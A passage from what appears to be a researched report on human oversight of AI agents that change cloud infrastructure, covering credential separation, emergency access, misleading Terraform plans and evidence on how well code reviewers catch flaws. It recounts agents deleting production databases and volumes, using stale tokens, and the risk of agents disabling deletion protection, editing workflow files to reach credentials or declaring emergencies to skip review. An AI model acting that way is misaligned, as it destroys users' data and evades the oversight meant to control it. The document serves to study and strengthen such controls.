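In the enforced version, the agent can propose changes but has no credentials for making them. A separate pipeline holds those credentials and uses them only on approved code. One common way to build this has five steps:

1. The agent runs in an isolated environment that contains no production keys. Its own token lets it push to working branches of one repository and open pull requests, but not approve or merge them.
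2. When it opens a pull request, the pipeline makes a plan with credentials that can read the live infrastructure but not change it.
3. A person approves the request at the merge gate.
4. The merge starts a new pipeline run, which proves to the cloud provider which repository and branch it is running for. The provider checks this and issues credentials for a role that can change only the resources in question.
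5. The pipeline applies the change, and the credentials expire soon afterwards, often within an hour.

The pipeline in HashiCorp's tutorial signs in to Amazon with a stored key that works until somebody replaces it. Anyone who copies such a key can use it months later from another machine, much as the agent at PocketOS used an old token. A short-lived credential soon stops working, and giving it few permissions limits the damage someone can do with a copy before it expires.

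The separation has weak points that a team needs to test. On GitHub, a pull request from a branch of the same repository can change the workflow files that run for that request. If those runs can read the production credentials, an agent could add a line that uses them before anyone approves the change. The cloud provider should therefore issue production credentials only to runs from the main branch. Making a plan also carries some risk. Terraform configuration can include small programs that run during the plan, so the credentials in step 2 should be read-only.

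Under this arrangement, Lemkin's agent would have had no route to the live data, and Crane's would have found no token. Grigorev's pipeline would have kept the state file out of his agent's reach, and `terraform destroy` would have failed because the agent had no credentials. Deleting the database would have required a proposed change with a plan that named it. Grigorev might still have approved the change, since he agreed to the `destroy` when the agent suggested it, but the plan would have given him a chance to see what would be deleted.

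Grigorev considers Atlantis, a tool that runs Terraform from pull requests, good practice but overkill for someone working alone, who would be approving his own requests. He also thought separate cloud accounts for development and production would be too much overhead. He chose deletion protection, independent backups and a separate Terraform project for the new site. This is reasonable for a course website run by one person, but it also suggests that enforced review will be rarest among small teams, where all three founders' incidents took place.

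### Agents that call the cloud directly

Some vendors want agents to skip the configuration file and send requests straight to the cloud provider. The Microsoft article on platform engineering argues for this approach, in which agents "bypass humans as API translators". It describes the usual chain of command-line tools, pipelines and pull requests as robust, but often slow and dependent on people who know the syntax well. An agent that reads the provider's current specification can use a new feature on the day it appears, without waiting for someone to update a Terraform module.

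In one of their examples, a company has an approved diagram of its network. The agent reads the diagram to see which networks and routes it may create, makes the changes through Azure's interface, and records the evidence in the document that explains the design. People would review the diagram, and perhaps a few high-risk steps, but not each change. For small, repetitive changes, this might use their attention better than reviewing a long queue of pull requests.

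The article says that policy enforcement moves into the agent's instructions, which are the same kind of safeguard that failed at Replit and PocketOS. It also describes Azure Policy, which checks requests inside the cloud platform and can deny those that break a rule. That check would work even if the agent misread the diagram. But a general rule can't determine whether a particular deletion is a good idea, so a harmful change that breaks no rule would go through without review.

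People can still review changes that agents make through direct calls. Railway's web dashboard collects proposed changes, shows them as a list of differences, and applies them only when someone presses "deploy". Abdelwahab says that Railway's own agent puts all destructive operations through this step. This is a form of change review without a repository, and it ensures that a person approves the changes if the agent can't press the button itself.

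Railway also offers a server through which other companies' agents can manage projects. It gives them short-lived tokens, and users choose which projects an agent may reach. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong resource, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The server leaves no long-lived token in a file, which addresses the PocketOS problem as long as no other tokens are stored where the agent can find them.

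### Emergency access

Even strict teams usually keep a way to bypass review in an emergency, often called break-glass access, which lets an authorized person change production directly. They need it because an outage can take down the code hosting site or pipeline that engineers would normally use for the repair, and at other times waiting for a reviewer would make the outage worse. In a careful setup, the person states a reason and receives powerful credentials for a short time, while the system alerts colleagues and records every command. Afterwards, the team reviews what happened and copies the repair into the code so that the next apply doesn't undo it.

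Review still happens, but only after the change has taken effect. Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation has the same structure and weakness, since a later review can't prevent a loss that has already happened. The team also has to make sure the review takes place, which is harder once the service is working again and everybody has gone back to other work.

An AI agent that responds to outages may find a fix within seconds, at a time when human review is slowest and waiting for it does the most harm, so there will be pressure to give the agent emergency access. But if the agent can also decide what counts as an emergency, it can bypass review whenever it gets stuck on a task. The agent at PocketOS deleted a volume though it faced no emergency, only a mismatched credential in a test environment.

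It is safer to let the agent diagnose the problem and draft the repair, while a person decides whether to open emergency access. The team can approve a few actions in advance for the agent to take alone, such as restarting a server or returning to the previous version of an application, provided it has tested that they are easy to reverse. The emergency credentials have to be stored where the agent can't read them. If people use them every week, the normal change process is probably too slow, and the team should fix that before emergency access becomes the usual way of making changes.

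## Can a reviewer tell what an agent's change will do?

If an agent has no production credentials, a person has to review its changes, and human control depends on what the reviewer can work out from the pull request. The reviewer can usually read both the diff, which shows the edited lines, and the plan, which lists the changes the tool would make to the infrastructure. An experienced engineer could guess the plan from the diff for many edits, but for some, the damage can't be seen in the diff at all.

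### A one-line edit that replaces a database

Suppose a company keeps its customer records in RDS, Amazon's managed database service, and the database's storage is unencrypted. Security scanners object to this. Snyk's *RDS instance is not using encrypted storage* rates the problem as medium severity and links it to rules such as GDPR and HIPAA, while AWS has a scanner of its own that rates it as high. An agent with the task of clearing the scanner's findings opens a pull request with this diff:

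```
  resource "aws_db_instance" "customers" {
    engine            = "postgres"
-   storage_encrypted = false
+   storage_encrypted = true
  }
```

It is hard to find anything wrong with this edit. It is short, it does what the scanners recommend, and the finding will disappear. Terraform's plan for it would look roughly like this (an illustration with an invented name and most lines omitted):

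```
  # aws_db_instance.customers must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "customers" {
      ~ id                = "db-EXAMPLE" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol `-/+` means that Terraform will destroy the database and then create a new one, which will be encrypted but empty. AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources* states that customers can encrypt an RDS database only when they create it, so Terraform can't turn on encryption in the existing database and has to replace it to match the configuration. According to AWS's *class CfnDBInstance (construct)*, Amazon's own infrastructure-as-code tool, CloudFormation, also creates an empty database and deletes the original if a change requires a replacement and the configuration doesn't name a snapshot (a stored copy of the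 data) to restore.

In *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user had in good faith added the encryption line to a live database and was alarmed to find that the plan would destroy it. The user had set `prevent_destroy`, which makes Terraform stop with an error instead of destroying a resource. The error message included two suggestions for continuing, one of which was to disable `prevent_destroy`. Prisma's point about warnings applies here too, because an agent trying to complete its task might follow that suggestion.

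A reviewer who looked up `storage_encrypted` might not have found a warning that changing it replaces the database. OpenFabr's *Resource: awsDbInstance* reproduces an older version of the documentation for Terraform's AWS plug-in. It marks several settings with "Forces new resource", including the database's identifier, but not `storage_encrypted`. The person who answered the forum question found the behavior in the plug-in's source code, where a `ForceNew` flag makes Terraform replace the database when that setting changes.

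The default settings offer little protection. In OpenFabr's copy, deletion protection is off, Amazon keeps automated backups for zero days, and deleting the database also deletes any automated backups. Pulumi, which makes a similar tool, lists the same defaults in its current documentation. Terraform takes a final snapshot before deleting a database unless the team opts out, but the forum user had opted out, and the basic example in OpenFabr's copy is also set to skip it.

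*Convert an unencrypted AWS RDS instance into an encrypted one* (2026), a playbook for the engineers who run GOV.UK, the British government's website, describes a safe procedure. The engineers take the application offline, make a snapshot of the database, make an encrypted copy of that snapshot, and have Terraform recreate the database from the copy. According to the playbook, this involves one to two hours of downtime.

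The plan for the safe procedure also shows Terraform replacing the database. It differs from the dangerous plan by a line that names the snapshot. A reviewer who refused every plan that destroys a database would block the correct procedure, and one who had learned to expect the destruction might not notice that the snapshot line was missing. Even with the line there, the plan looks the same whether the engineers took the snapshot an hour ago with the application offline, or last month with customers still using it. In the second case, the company would lose a month of records. To find out which it is, the reviewer has to ask someone or look at the snapshot herself.

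### What a plan leaves out

A plan is usually right about the operations Terraform will perform. A reviewer also needs to know what those operations will lead to, but several things can prevent her from working that out.

One unknown value can hide a large part of the plan. Suppose an agent creates a storage bucket and an access policy for it. The policy contains the bucket's identifier, which Amazon hasn't assigned yet, so Terraform may print "known after apply" in place of the entire policy. The reviewer then has to read the policy in the code and fill in the missing value. This is manageable for one bucket, but in a pull request that creates a whole environment, much of the plan may be hidden this way.

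Third-party modules cause a different difficulty, because the team's own files contain only a few settings and someone else's code determines the rest. The plan is far more useful than the diff here, since it lists every resource the module will create or alter. But a module can attach scripts to resources, and the plan leaves out their effects because Terraform can't predict them.

Generated configuration can also change without the team editing anything. In *Can't push updates due to Cloudformation RDS template change*, a customer of the deployment platform Convox wanted to release a small update to an application. Convox had started setting the database's encryption option to `false` instead of leaving it blank, although both leave the database unencrypted. The new line would have made CloudFormation replace the database, and CloudFormation rejected the update only because the database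 had a custom name. A reviewer comparing the two templates would have had to know that explicitly setting an option to its default can cause CloudFormation to delete a database.

A plan can also include changes that have nothing to do with the author's edit. *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, another thread on HashiCorp's forum, describes a team that made a minor edit unrelated to its database and got a plan to destroy and recreate the database. The configuration had specified encryption, but the team had created the database from an unencrypted snapshot, so the database did not match the configuration. The only clue the user could find was that `storage_encrypted` would change from false to true. The team discovered this in its development environment and was due to create the production database the following Monday.

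Drift has the same effect, since the next plan includes a proposal to undo it, whoever makes that plan. An agent could accurately describe its own edit as minor and still submit a plan with serious consequences. Some differences aren't drift. According to OpenFabr's copy, Amazon may hold a database modification until the next maintenance window, and Terraform can report a difference in the meantime because the modification hasn't happened yet.

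All of this assumes that the state file is right, which it wasn't in Grigorev's case. A reviewer might notice a plan for a hundred resources when she expected six, but if the file were missing only one database, the plan could look like an ordinary request to create one.

Permissions are harder still, because what an account can do depends on all its rules together. Suppose an agent's role already allows it to assign any existing role to a server, but not to start one. This does little harm by itself. The agent then asks for permission to start servers to run tests. If the reviewer agrees, the agent can start a server with an administrator's role and put any commands in the server's startup script. The plan shows the new permission but not the older one, because the older one isn't changing. To see the danger, the reviewer would have to look up the role's other permissions and know that the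 two are dangerous together.

Finally, a plan can't show whether the change serves its purpose. The reviewer can see from it that Terraform will create twenty large servers, but not whether the company needs them. The agent may explain the need in the pull request description, but that explanation is soft information in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

### What agents put in their changes

These difficulties matter more if agents' changes are larger or riskier than people's. The best evidence so far comes from Barrak and colleagues, who could label the authorship of 349,156 of the pull requests they collected. The table leaves out bots, which mostly upgrade dependencies, and keeps the study's division between disclosed and silent agents.

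| | People | Silent agents | Disclosed agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median lines changed | 71 | 302 | 247 |
| Median files changed | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Creates new infrastructure | 21.4% | 19.9% | 34.0% |
| Extends existing infrastructure | 20.2% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Broadens permissions | 9.8% | 14.2% | 9.5% |

The typical agent change is about four times the size of the typical human one, but the ranges overlap a good deal. A randomly chosen silent-agent pull request would be larger than a randomly chosen human one roughly two times in three. Agents and people both typically make two commits per pull request, so agents' changes are larger because each commit contains more code.

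Disclosed agents also create new infrastructure more often than people do, and extend existing infrastructure less often. This partly helps reviewers, because a new database has no records to lose. But plans for new resources contain the most values that nobody can check beforehand, and the reviewer must judge a whole design instead of one changed line.

The difference in permissions is suggestive at most, because the error margins don't rule out chance. But the researchers report that 24.1% of agents' extensions to existing infrastructure broadened somebody's access. Such changes are too common for a reviewer to treat as exceptions, and reviewing them should include looking at the permissions already in place.

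Barrak and colleagues also tried to label changes that would destroy or replace resources holding data. They estimated that 8.5% of people's changes would do this, compared with 4.5% of silent agents' and 1.6% of disclosed agents'. The researchers call this result tentative, and the sample used to check the labels contained only three destructive changes. Two AI models assigned the labels from each request's title, description and diff. The plan was included only if someone had pasted it into the description. Without the plan, labeling the encryption edit correctly would have required knowledge of Amazon's rule about existing databases.

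The labeling exercise offers some support for premise 2. Two of the researchers independently classified 240 pull requests by what each request did to the infrastructure (create, extend, upgrade and so on). They agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed slightly less, at 0.85, on which type of resource the change affected. So people with written definitions and enough time can tell what kind of change a request makes. Predicting the consequences is much harder, and working reviewers rarely have as much time as researchers.

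### How many errors do agents make?

Barrak and colleagues compared the quality of agents' and people's changes by looking for six "sustainability smells", choices that may waste resources or cause trouble later. These include oversized servers, fixed capacity that can't shrink, very long log retention, and a state file with no shared storage. The researchers matched each agent's Terraform pull request with the human one closest in time from the same repository, which left 2,645 pairs that changed Amazon configurations. Agents introduced at least one smell in 10.4% of the pairs and people in 10.3%.

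With that many pairs, the study would probably have found a large difference if there were one. Only 351 pairs involved disclosed agents, too few to draw a conclusion from the rates of 15.1% and 13.1%. Any untraced agent work among the "human" requests would also make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Most of the smells came from configurations that didn't set up shared storage for their state file. This problem affected 7.7% of agents' requests and 7.6% of people's. Grigorev's trouble also began with a state file that wasn't in shared storage. The risk is greatest in requests that set up new infrastructure. About 39% of agents' requests of this kind and 40% of people's introduced a smell, usually this one.

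Reviewers evidently let many smells through. In the pairs where maintainers merged both requests, the rates were still 8.9% and 8.8%. Some of these smells were deliberate choices. The researchers checked 114 confirmed smells and found a stated reason for 28, such as a legal requirement to keep logs for a year or a benchmark that needed large servers. A reviewer who read only the plan would have seen the long retention period or the large servers, but not the reason.

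The study did not measure outages or security failures. A configuration could have none of the six smells and still expose a customer database to the internet. Equal rates of smells therefore don't show that agents' changes are as safe as people's.

Benchmarks address correctness more directly. Kon and others introduced IaC-Eval in 2024 to test whether language models could write working infrastructure code. It is now mainly useful as a starting point, because today's agents use much stronger models. A 2025 study by Nekrasov and others found that models invented Terraform resources and arguments. Terraform can catch most of these errors without a reviewer, because it checks the configuration against the plug-in's list of valid settings before it produces a plan. In 2026, Vargas and others used automated analysis to test the security of AI-written Amazon configurations.

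A benchmark score is still a poor guide to how often a reviewer will face a dangerous change. Benchmarks mostly test code that a model writes on request, while the encryption edit is dangerous only because the database already exists and has records in it. The same line would be correct and advisable in the configuration of a new database. As models improve, a larger share of their mistakes will be valid code that does something nobody wanted, which a reviewer has to find because Terraform won't reject it.

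### What the declarative form hides

Declarative files are still easier to review than scripts. A reviewer can compare the described result with what the company wants, without working through a list of steps in her head. Because the tool works out the steps itself, it can also list them before it acts, which an ordinary script can't do. A log of an agent's commands is even less useful than a script, because it's available only after the commands have run, and the few that mattered may be buried among hundreds of searches and failed attempts.

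For the encryption edit, however, a script would have been easier to review. It would have needed a command to delete the database, and few engineers would approve a script containing `delete-db-instance` without asking why. The declarative file has no such command because its author states only the result and leaves the steps to Terraform. The plan does show the deletion, but a team that gives its reviewers only the diff, or only the three counts, hides it from them.

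The file also describes the database but not the records in it. Replacing a full database with an empty, encrypted one therefore satisfies Burgess's definition of convergence, because the tool reaches the described state. If the reviewer approved the edit and someone ran another plan the next morning, Terraform would report that the infrastructure matched the configuration.

How far a reviewer can trust a readable file depends on the resource. For a web server that stores nothing, the end state is nearly all that matters, so she can understand the change by reading the file. For databases, disks and encryption keys, she also needs to know how Terraform will reach the end state and what the old resource contains. For permissions, even the correct end state can mislead her, because the edited rule may be harmless by itself but harmful in combination with a rule that isn't on the screen.

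## How much did human review catch before AI wrote the changes?

A reviewer may miss a problem even when the diff and the plan contain everything she needs to find it. Long before AI agents opened pull requests, researchers were measuring how often this happens. Nearly all their studies cover application code, so they give a baseline for human review but no error rate for Terraform plans.

Formal review began with code inspections, which Michael Fagan described in 1976. A group went through a program line by line in long meetings. Beck recalls in *Party of One for Code Review!* that hardly anyone did this because it was too much work. Most companies settled on a lighter form, in which one or two colleagues read a change on screen when they have time.

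### What reviewers at Microsoft and Google found

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what Microsoft's developers wanted from review with what they got. Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 people at work, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Of the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their top reason for review, but only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects. Most of these pointed out small logic errors, such as a forgotten corner case, and only five concerned security. Twice as many comments suggested tidier or more readable code as pointed out defects.

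Nobody knows how many defects the changes contained, so this doesn't prove that reviewers missed many, but the interviews suggest that they missed some. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while overlooking security problems in the same change. Developers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, which depended on what they already knew. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more detailed.

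Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, studied about nine million changes at Google, where review is compulsory. The median change had 24 lines and one reviewer, and the whole review process took less than four hours. The median developer reviewed four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours on them, or very roughly 40 minutes per change. Google's reviewers probably had enough time to read what they approved.

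Even so, reviewers seldom found bugs. Sadowski and colleagues asked Google engineers about a change each had recently submitted, and only two of the 44 who replied (about 4.5%) said the review comments had revealed a bug. All 44 still agreed that review at Google was valuable. Google's developers committed some 20,000 changes every working day, so if the survey were representative, reviewers would be finding bugs in about 900 of them. The sample is far too small to rely on that figure (the true rate could be below 1% or as high as 15%), but it shows how review can benefit a company even though a single reviewer hardly ever finds anything and so gets little practice at refusing changes.

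### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers can measure what share of flaws reviewers catch only if they already know the flaws in the code. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 146 volunteers, most of them software developers, reviewed a change of about 140 lines without being told that the study was about security. One version of the change allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone enters database code and the program runs it. The other version accepted negative numbers, which users could exploit. Checking the input would fix either flaw, but 52 of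 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection and only 14 of 66 (21%) found the negative-number flaw.

The researchers then told the reviewers that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen more found the SQL injection and seven more found the negative-number flaw. The remaining 60, or 41% of all participants, missed the flaw both times.

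*Less is More* (2022) tested whether instructions help reviewers catch flaws. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code that registered users on a website. The code had two flaws: it could write an unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm with well-known weaknesses.

| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
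| Nothing about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a checklist of the seven relevant items | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

A one-sentence prompt about security made a very large difference, and the checklists added little or nothing. The only reviewer who found the logged password without a prompt worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about this kind of mistake. The most common reason reviewers gave for missing it was that they were concentrating on something else, such as readability.

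The same thing could happen with the encryption edit that replaces a database. A reviewer who checks whether the Terraform code is correct may approve the edit. She will probably look for the deletion if she has to answer "does this plan destroy anything that holds data?", and adding that question to every pull request takes almost no effort.

A team can't use the exact percentages to predict how well its own reviewers would do. The volunteers were reading unfamiliar code, couldn't question its author and faced no consequences for missing a flaw, so colleagues on a real team may do better. But the volunteers had only one short change to read, so a busy team may do worse. The effect of the instructions is more trustworthy than the percentages, because all four groups reviewed the same code.

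Adding reviewers helps, but several can still miss the same flaw. If each reviewer independently had a 21% chance of finding the negative-number flaw, two would catch it 38% of the time (1 − 0.79²) and five 69%. Real reviewers tend to overlook the same things, so the gain would be smaller.

### Larger changes and faster reading

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analyzed records from programmers who had learned to review their own work at a measured pace. Reading speed affected how many defects they removed, even after accounting for ability. When they read 200 lines an hour or fewer, they found more than half of the defects in their code.

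AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers find fewer defects per line as the amount of code grows. It recommends at most 200 lines per review, with 400 as the absolute limit, and warns that anyone who reviews more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. One weakness of the figures is that they come from Smart Bear, which sells review software. Another is that large changes often contain repetitive or generated code, which may have fewer defects per line to find.

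At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would read Google's median change in about seven minutes. The median infrastructure request from a disclosed agent in Barrak and colleagues' data has 247 lines and would take about 74 minutes.

For infrastructure, however, the number of lines changed is a poor guide to risk. The encryption edit changed one line and would have passed any size limit.

### Approvals without comments

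Doğan summarizes two studies of the effects of review across whole projects, one of three open-source projects and one of 3,126 projects on GitHub. In both, code that got more review had fewer problems later. Bavota and Russo (2015) cite similar findings in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*. These are correlations, and projects that review more may also test more or employ better programmers. Many open-source projects require review and still discover large numbers of vulnerabilities after release (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021).

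One possible reason is that some reviewers read very little of the change. In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024) found that 64.7% of the pull requests they examined from five large projects had gone through review without a comment. They call a superficial review an "LGTM smell", after "looks good to me", the customary words of approval. When they checked reviews by hand, they found this smell 3.5 times as often in reviews without comments as in those with comments.

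The ratio of 3.5 doesn't show how common superficial reviews are, so we can't conclude that 64.7% of the pull requests were rubber-stamped. If 5% of the commented reviews were superficial, 17.5% of the silent ones would be. If 20% of the commented reviews were superficial, the share of silent ones would rise to 70%.

A careful reviewer can have several reasons for writing nothing:

- The change may be tiny and correct. More than a tenth of Google's changes altered a single line, and most got no comment apart from the approval.
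- She may have talked to the author. Microsoft's reviewers did this in person for 20% to 40% of reviews, according to Bacchelli and Bird.
- Automatic checks may already have dealt with formatting and other small matters.
- The author may know the code well. At Google, developers in their first year typically got more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues.

A comment doesn't prove careful reading either. Several Microsoft developers said reviewers comment on style to avoid the work of a proper review.

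Gön and colleagues also found that authors added commits more often after a silent approval than after a commented one. Without the setting that makes approvals lapse, nobody has to approve those commits. But the study found no significant difference in how often people reopened the issues the changes were meant to resolve. Silent approvals may let through no more bugs than commented ones, or reviewers may have been silent mainly about easy changes.

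Voss points out in *The Merge Is the Signature* that the history looks the same whether someone studied a change, clicked the button in a hurry or let a rule merge it automatically. Beck, a well-known programmer whose post was sponsored by an AI-review company, admits he has approved changes because he didn't have time to understand them. A team that wants to know how often this happens would learn more by planting a flawed change, as the experimenters did, than by counting comments, which won't show it. The team would need to block the merge in case somebody approves the change.

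### Approval by outside boards

Some companies also require approval from outside the team, often from a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists that authorizes changes to production. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research program that surveys people who build and run software, has compared teams with and without this requirement. Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported in *Accelerate* (2018) that the teams that needed outside approval delivered changes more slowly, and they found no sign that fewer of those teams' changes failed. DORA's 2019 *State of DevOps* report reached the same conclusion.

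This correlation can't show that boards are useless. A company may set up a board because its systems are fragile or it has just had a serious outage. The board could then have lowered the company's failure rate to the same level as everyone else's. Banks and other regulated companies are also more likely to have both boards and old systems that are slow to change. And boards have purposes that a failure rate doesn't measure, such as preventing one employee from making a fraudulent change alone.

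Still, the findings are evidence against the claim that another layer of approval makes changes safer, since a large benefit should have shown up in the surveys. The Microsoft study suggests that none did because reviewers who don't know the code give shallower feedback, and board members usually know it less well than the author's teammates do. Delay can make this worse, because teams that have to wait for a monthly meeting tend to save up their changes and submit them together.

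### What review does besides finding faults

Code review has a disappointing record if judged only by the faults it finds, but companies also expect other benefits from it. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) brings together five studies of these expectations, which include learning, shared ownership of the code and knowing what colleagues are doing.

The evidence that people learn from reviewing changes is fairly good. Sadowski and colleagues found that Google's developers had seen clearly more files than they had edited, because they had reviewed the others. Reviewing also helps people keep control. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, someone who has reviewed a system's earlier changes needs less effort to become informed about the next one, so she is better placed to refuse it.

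Review may also make authors more careful. A manager at Microsoft thought that having to explain code to colleagues raised its quality, and that this might matter more than what the reviewers found. Google introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. The evidence for this is mostly opinion, and the effect is hard to measure because careful authors leave fewer defects for reviewers to comment on.

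The third benefit is responsibility. Microsoft's managers wanted to be sure that nobody could change the code secretly, and Greiler's *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast* lists keeping out arbitrary code among the purposes of Google's reviews. Enforced review achieves this even if the reviewer is poor at spotting flaws, because the author needs another person's agreement and that person's name is recorded. However, a name alone doesn't meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

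Review may not make AI agents more careful the way it does human authors, but it becomes more important for sharing knowledge. Without a human author who understands the change, the reviewer may be the only person on the team who ever does.

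## What happens to review when AI agents write most of the changes?

Google's median developer reviewed four changes a week when people wrote nearly all of them. AI agents have since added many more. Barrak and colleagues found about 12,700 infrastructure pull requests on GitHub for January 2025 and 35,400 for May 2026. Fewer than 100 a month showed traces of agents before May 2025, but 8,057 did in May 2026, about 23% of that month's total. Agents don't yet write most public infrastructure changes, but their share is higher at some companies. At one software company discussed below, about 90% of all pull requests were labeled as AI-written by April 2026.

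Critics of relying on review mainly argue that reviewers have less time for each change as the number grows, and that they stop looking carefully when nearly every change turns out to be fine.

### Less time for each change

Suppose three reviewers can each spend three hours a day reading changes, or 540 minutes in total. Suppose also that 2% of changes are harmful, and that a reviewer who reads a harmful change for t minutes notices the harm with probability 1 − exp(−t/15), which is 63% after 15 minutes and 86% after 30. These numbers are all invented. The table shows the results if the reviewers spend the same amount of time on each change.

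| Changes a day | Minutes for each | Harmful changes a day | Caught | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 18 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 60 | 9 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 120 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 0.62 | 1.78 |
| 240 | 2.25 | 4.8 | 0.67 | 4.13 |

Going from 30 to 240 changes a day multiplies the number of missed harmful changes by about 23. A factor of 8 comes from the larger number of changes, and a factor of almost 3 from spending less time reading each one. The reviewers catch slightly more harmful changes than before, but they can't catch more than 0.72 a day, however many changes arrive.

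The result depends heavily on the share of changes that are harmful. If only one agent change in about 1,100 did harm, instead of one in 50, the team could take 240 changes a day and miss no more harmful ones than it did with 30. Barrak and colleagues found that agents and people introduce smells at the same rate, which gives no reason to expect such a large difference, although a smell is not the same as harm.

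The fixed 540 minutes of reviewing time matter too, but hiring more reviewers is expensive. Giving each of the 240 changes the original 18 minutes would take eight times as many reviewers, who would still miss 1.4 harmful changes a day. Getting back to 0.18 a day would take about 49 minutes per change and 22 times the original total reviewing time.

The detection formula probably overestimates how much reviewers catch in some cases and underestimates it in others. A reviewer who needs five minutes to work out what a change is for will catch nothing in 2.25 minutes. But if she knows to look for deleted databases, she can check a plan for them in a few seconds. The example also leaves out tests, machine-enforced rules and AI reviewers, which might stop some harmful changes before they reach her.

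### When nearly every change is fine

With 30 changes a day, the reviewers in the example find something harmful in one change out of 72. With 240 a day, they find something harmful in one out of 359. If the agents then improved enough that reviewers again missed only 0.18 harmful changes a day, the whole team would catch one harmful change every 34 working days, after approving about 8,200 others. Better agents would therefore make up for the reviewers' lack of time, but would also give them less reason to keep looking.

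A similar problem occurs in visual search. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people who search images for an object are more likely to miss it when it seldom appears. Reading a Terraform plan is different from scanning an image, so the effect may not be the same size. But the experiments with planted flaws described earlier may overstate how well reviewers catch flaws, because every participant received a flawed change, while a working reviewer has usually just approved dozens of changes with nothing wrong in them.

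Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could make this worse. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias (cited in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). This supports putting the approver's name on every change. However, reviewers who take that accountability seriously will need longer for each change, and the company has to accept the growing queue.

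Green (2021) is more pessimistic in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He reviewed research on how people work with algorithms in government and elsewhere, and concluded that the vast majority of it suggests people can't provide the oversight that policies expect of them. He also argues that when oversight fails, these policies do harm by giving officials a false sense of security about adopting an algorithm and by making vendors and policymakers less accountable for the damage it does.

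The same could happen with infrastructure if a company gives an agent wider permissions because a person must approve each change. If that person approves whatever the agent proposes, the company would have been safer with no reviewer and a more restricted agent. Green's evidence applies less well to simple factual checks. A reviewer can see whether a plan destroys a database, but judging whether a new network design is sensible is much harder, and she may defer to the agent.

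The reviewer may also get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyzes well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. It describes how responsibility can fall on someone who had only limited control over what the system did. EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

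A reviewer with 2.25 minutes per change is in this position. The log will show that she approved the change that deleted the records, and both her employer and the agent's developer can point to that. Amazon's description of the Kiro incident as "user error" partly fits Elish's pattern, because the agent reportedly chose the deletion.

### How often agents' changes go through without review

Evidence from GitHub suggests that many agents' changes get no visible review. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, all from projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They focused on changes to both an application and its infrastructure, which made up about 4.5% of agents' changes. Most of these edited the workflow files that test and deploy the code, while fewer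 than one in ten edited Terraform or similar files.

Soualhi and Suleiman call a merge silent if nobody except the author reviewed or commented on the change, not counting bots. Only one of their two datasets covered people's changes as well as agents'. To see what difference infrastructure files made, they paired each change that mixed infrastructure and application files with an application-only change by the same agent that touched a similar number of application files.

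| | Agents, larger dataset | Agents, smaller dataset | People, smaller dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched pairs | 687 | 80 | 79 |
| Application-only changes merged silently | 47.2% | 42.5% | 21.5% |
| Mixed changes merged silently | 43.1% | 56.2% | 19.0% |

Half of the agents' silent merges took less than 31 minutes. When somebody reviewed a mixed change, the median time to merge was 50 hours in the larger dataset and 16 hours in the smaller one. These times don't measure how much work reviewing takes, because they include waiting and because difficult changes probably attract more review.

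The two datasets give conflicting evidence on whether maintainers, the people who run a project, are more careful with infrastructure. When a change included infrastructure, silent merges were slightly less common in the larger dataset but more common in the smaller one. The second result is of borderline statistical significance, and the 56.2% represents just 45 changes.

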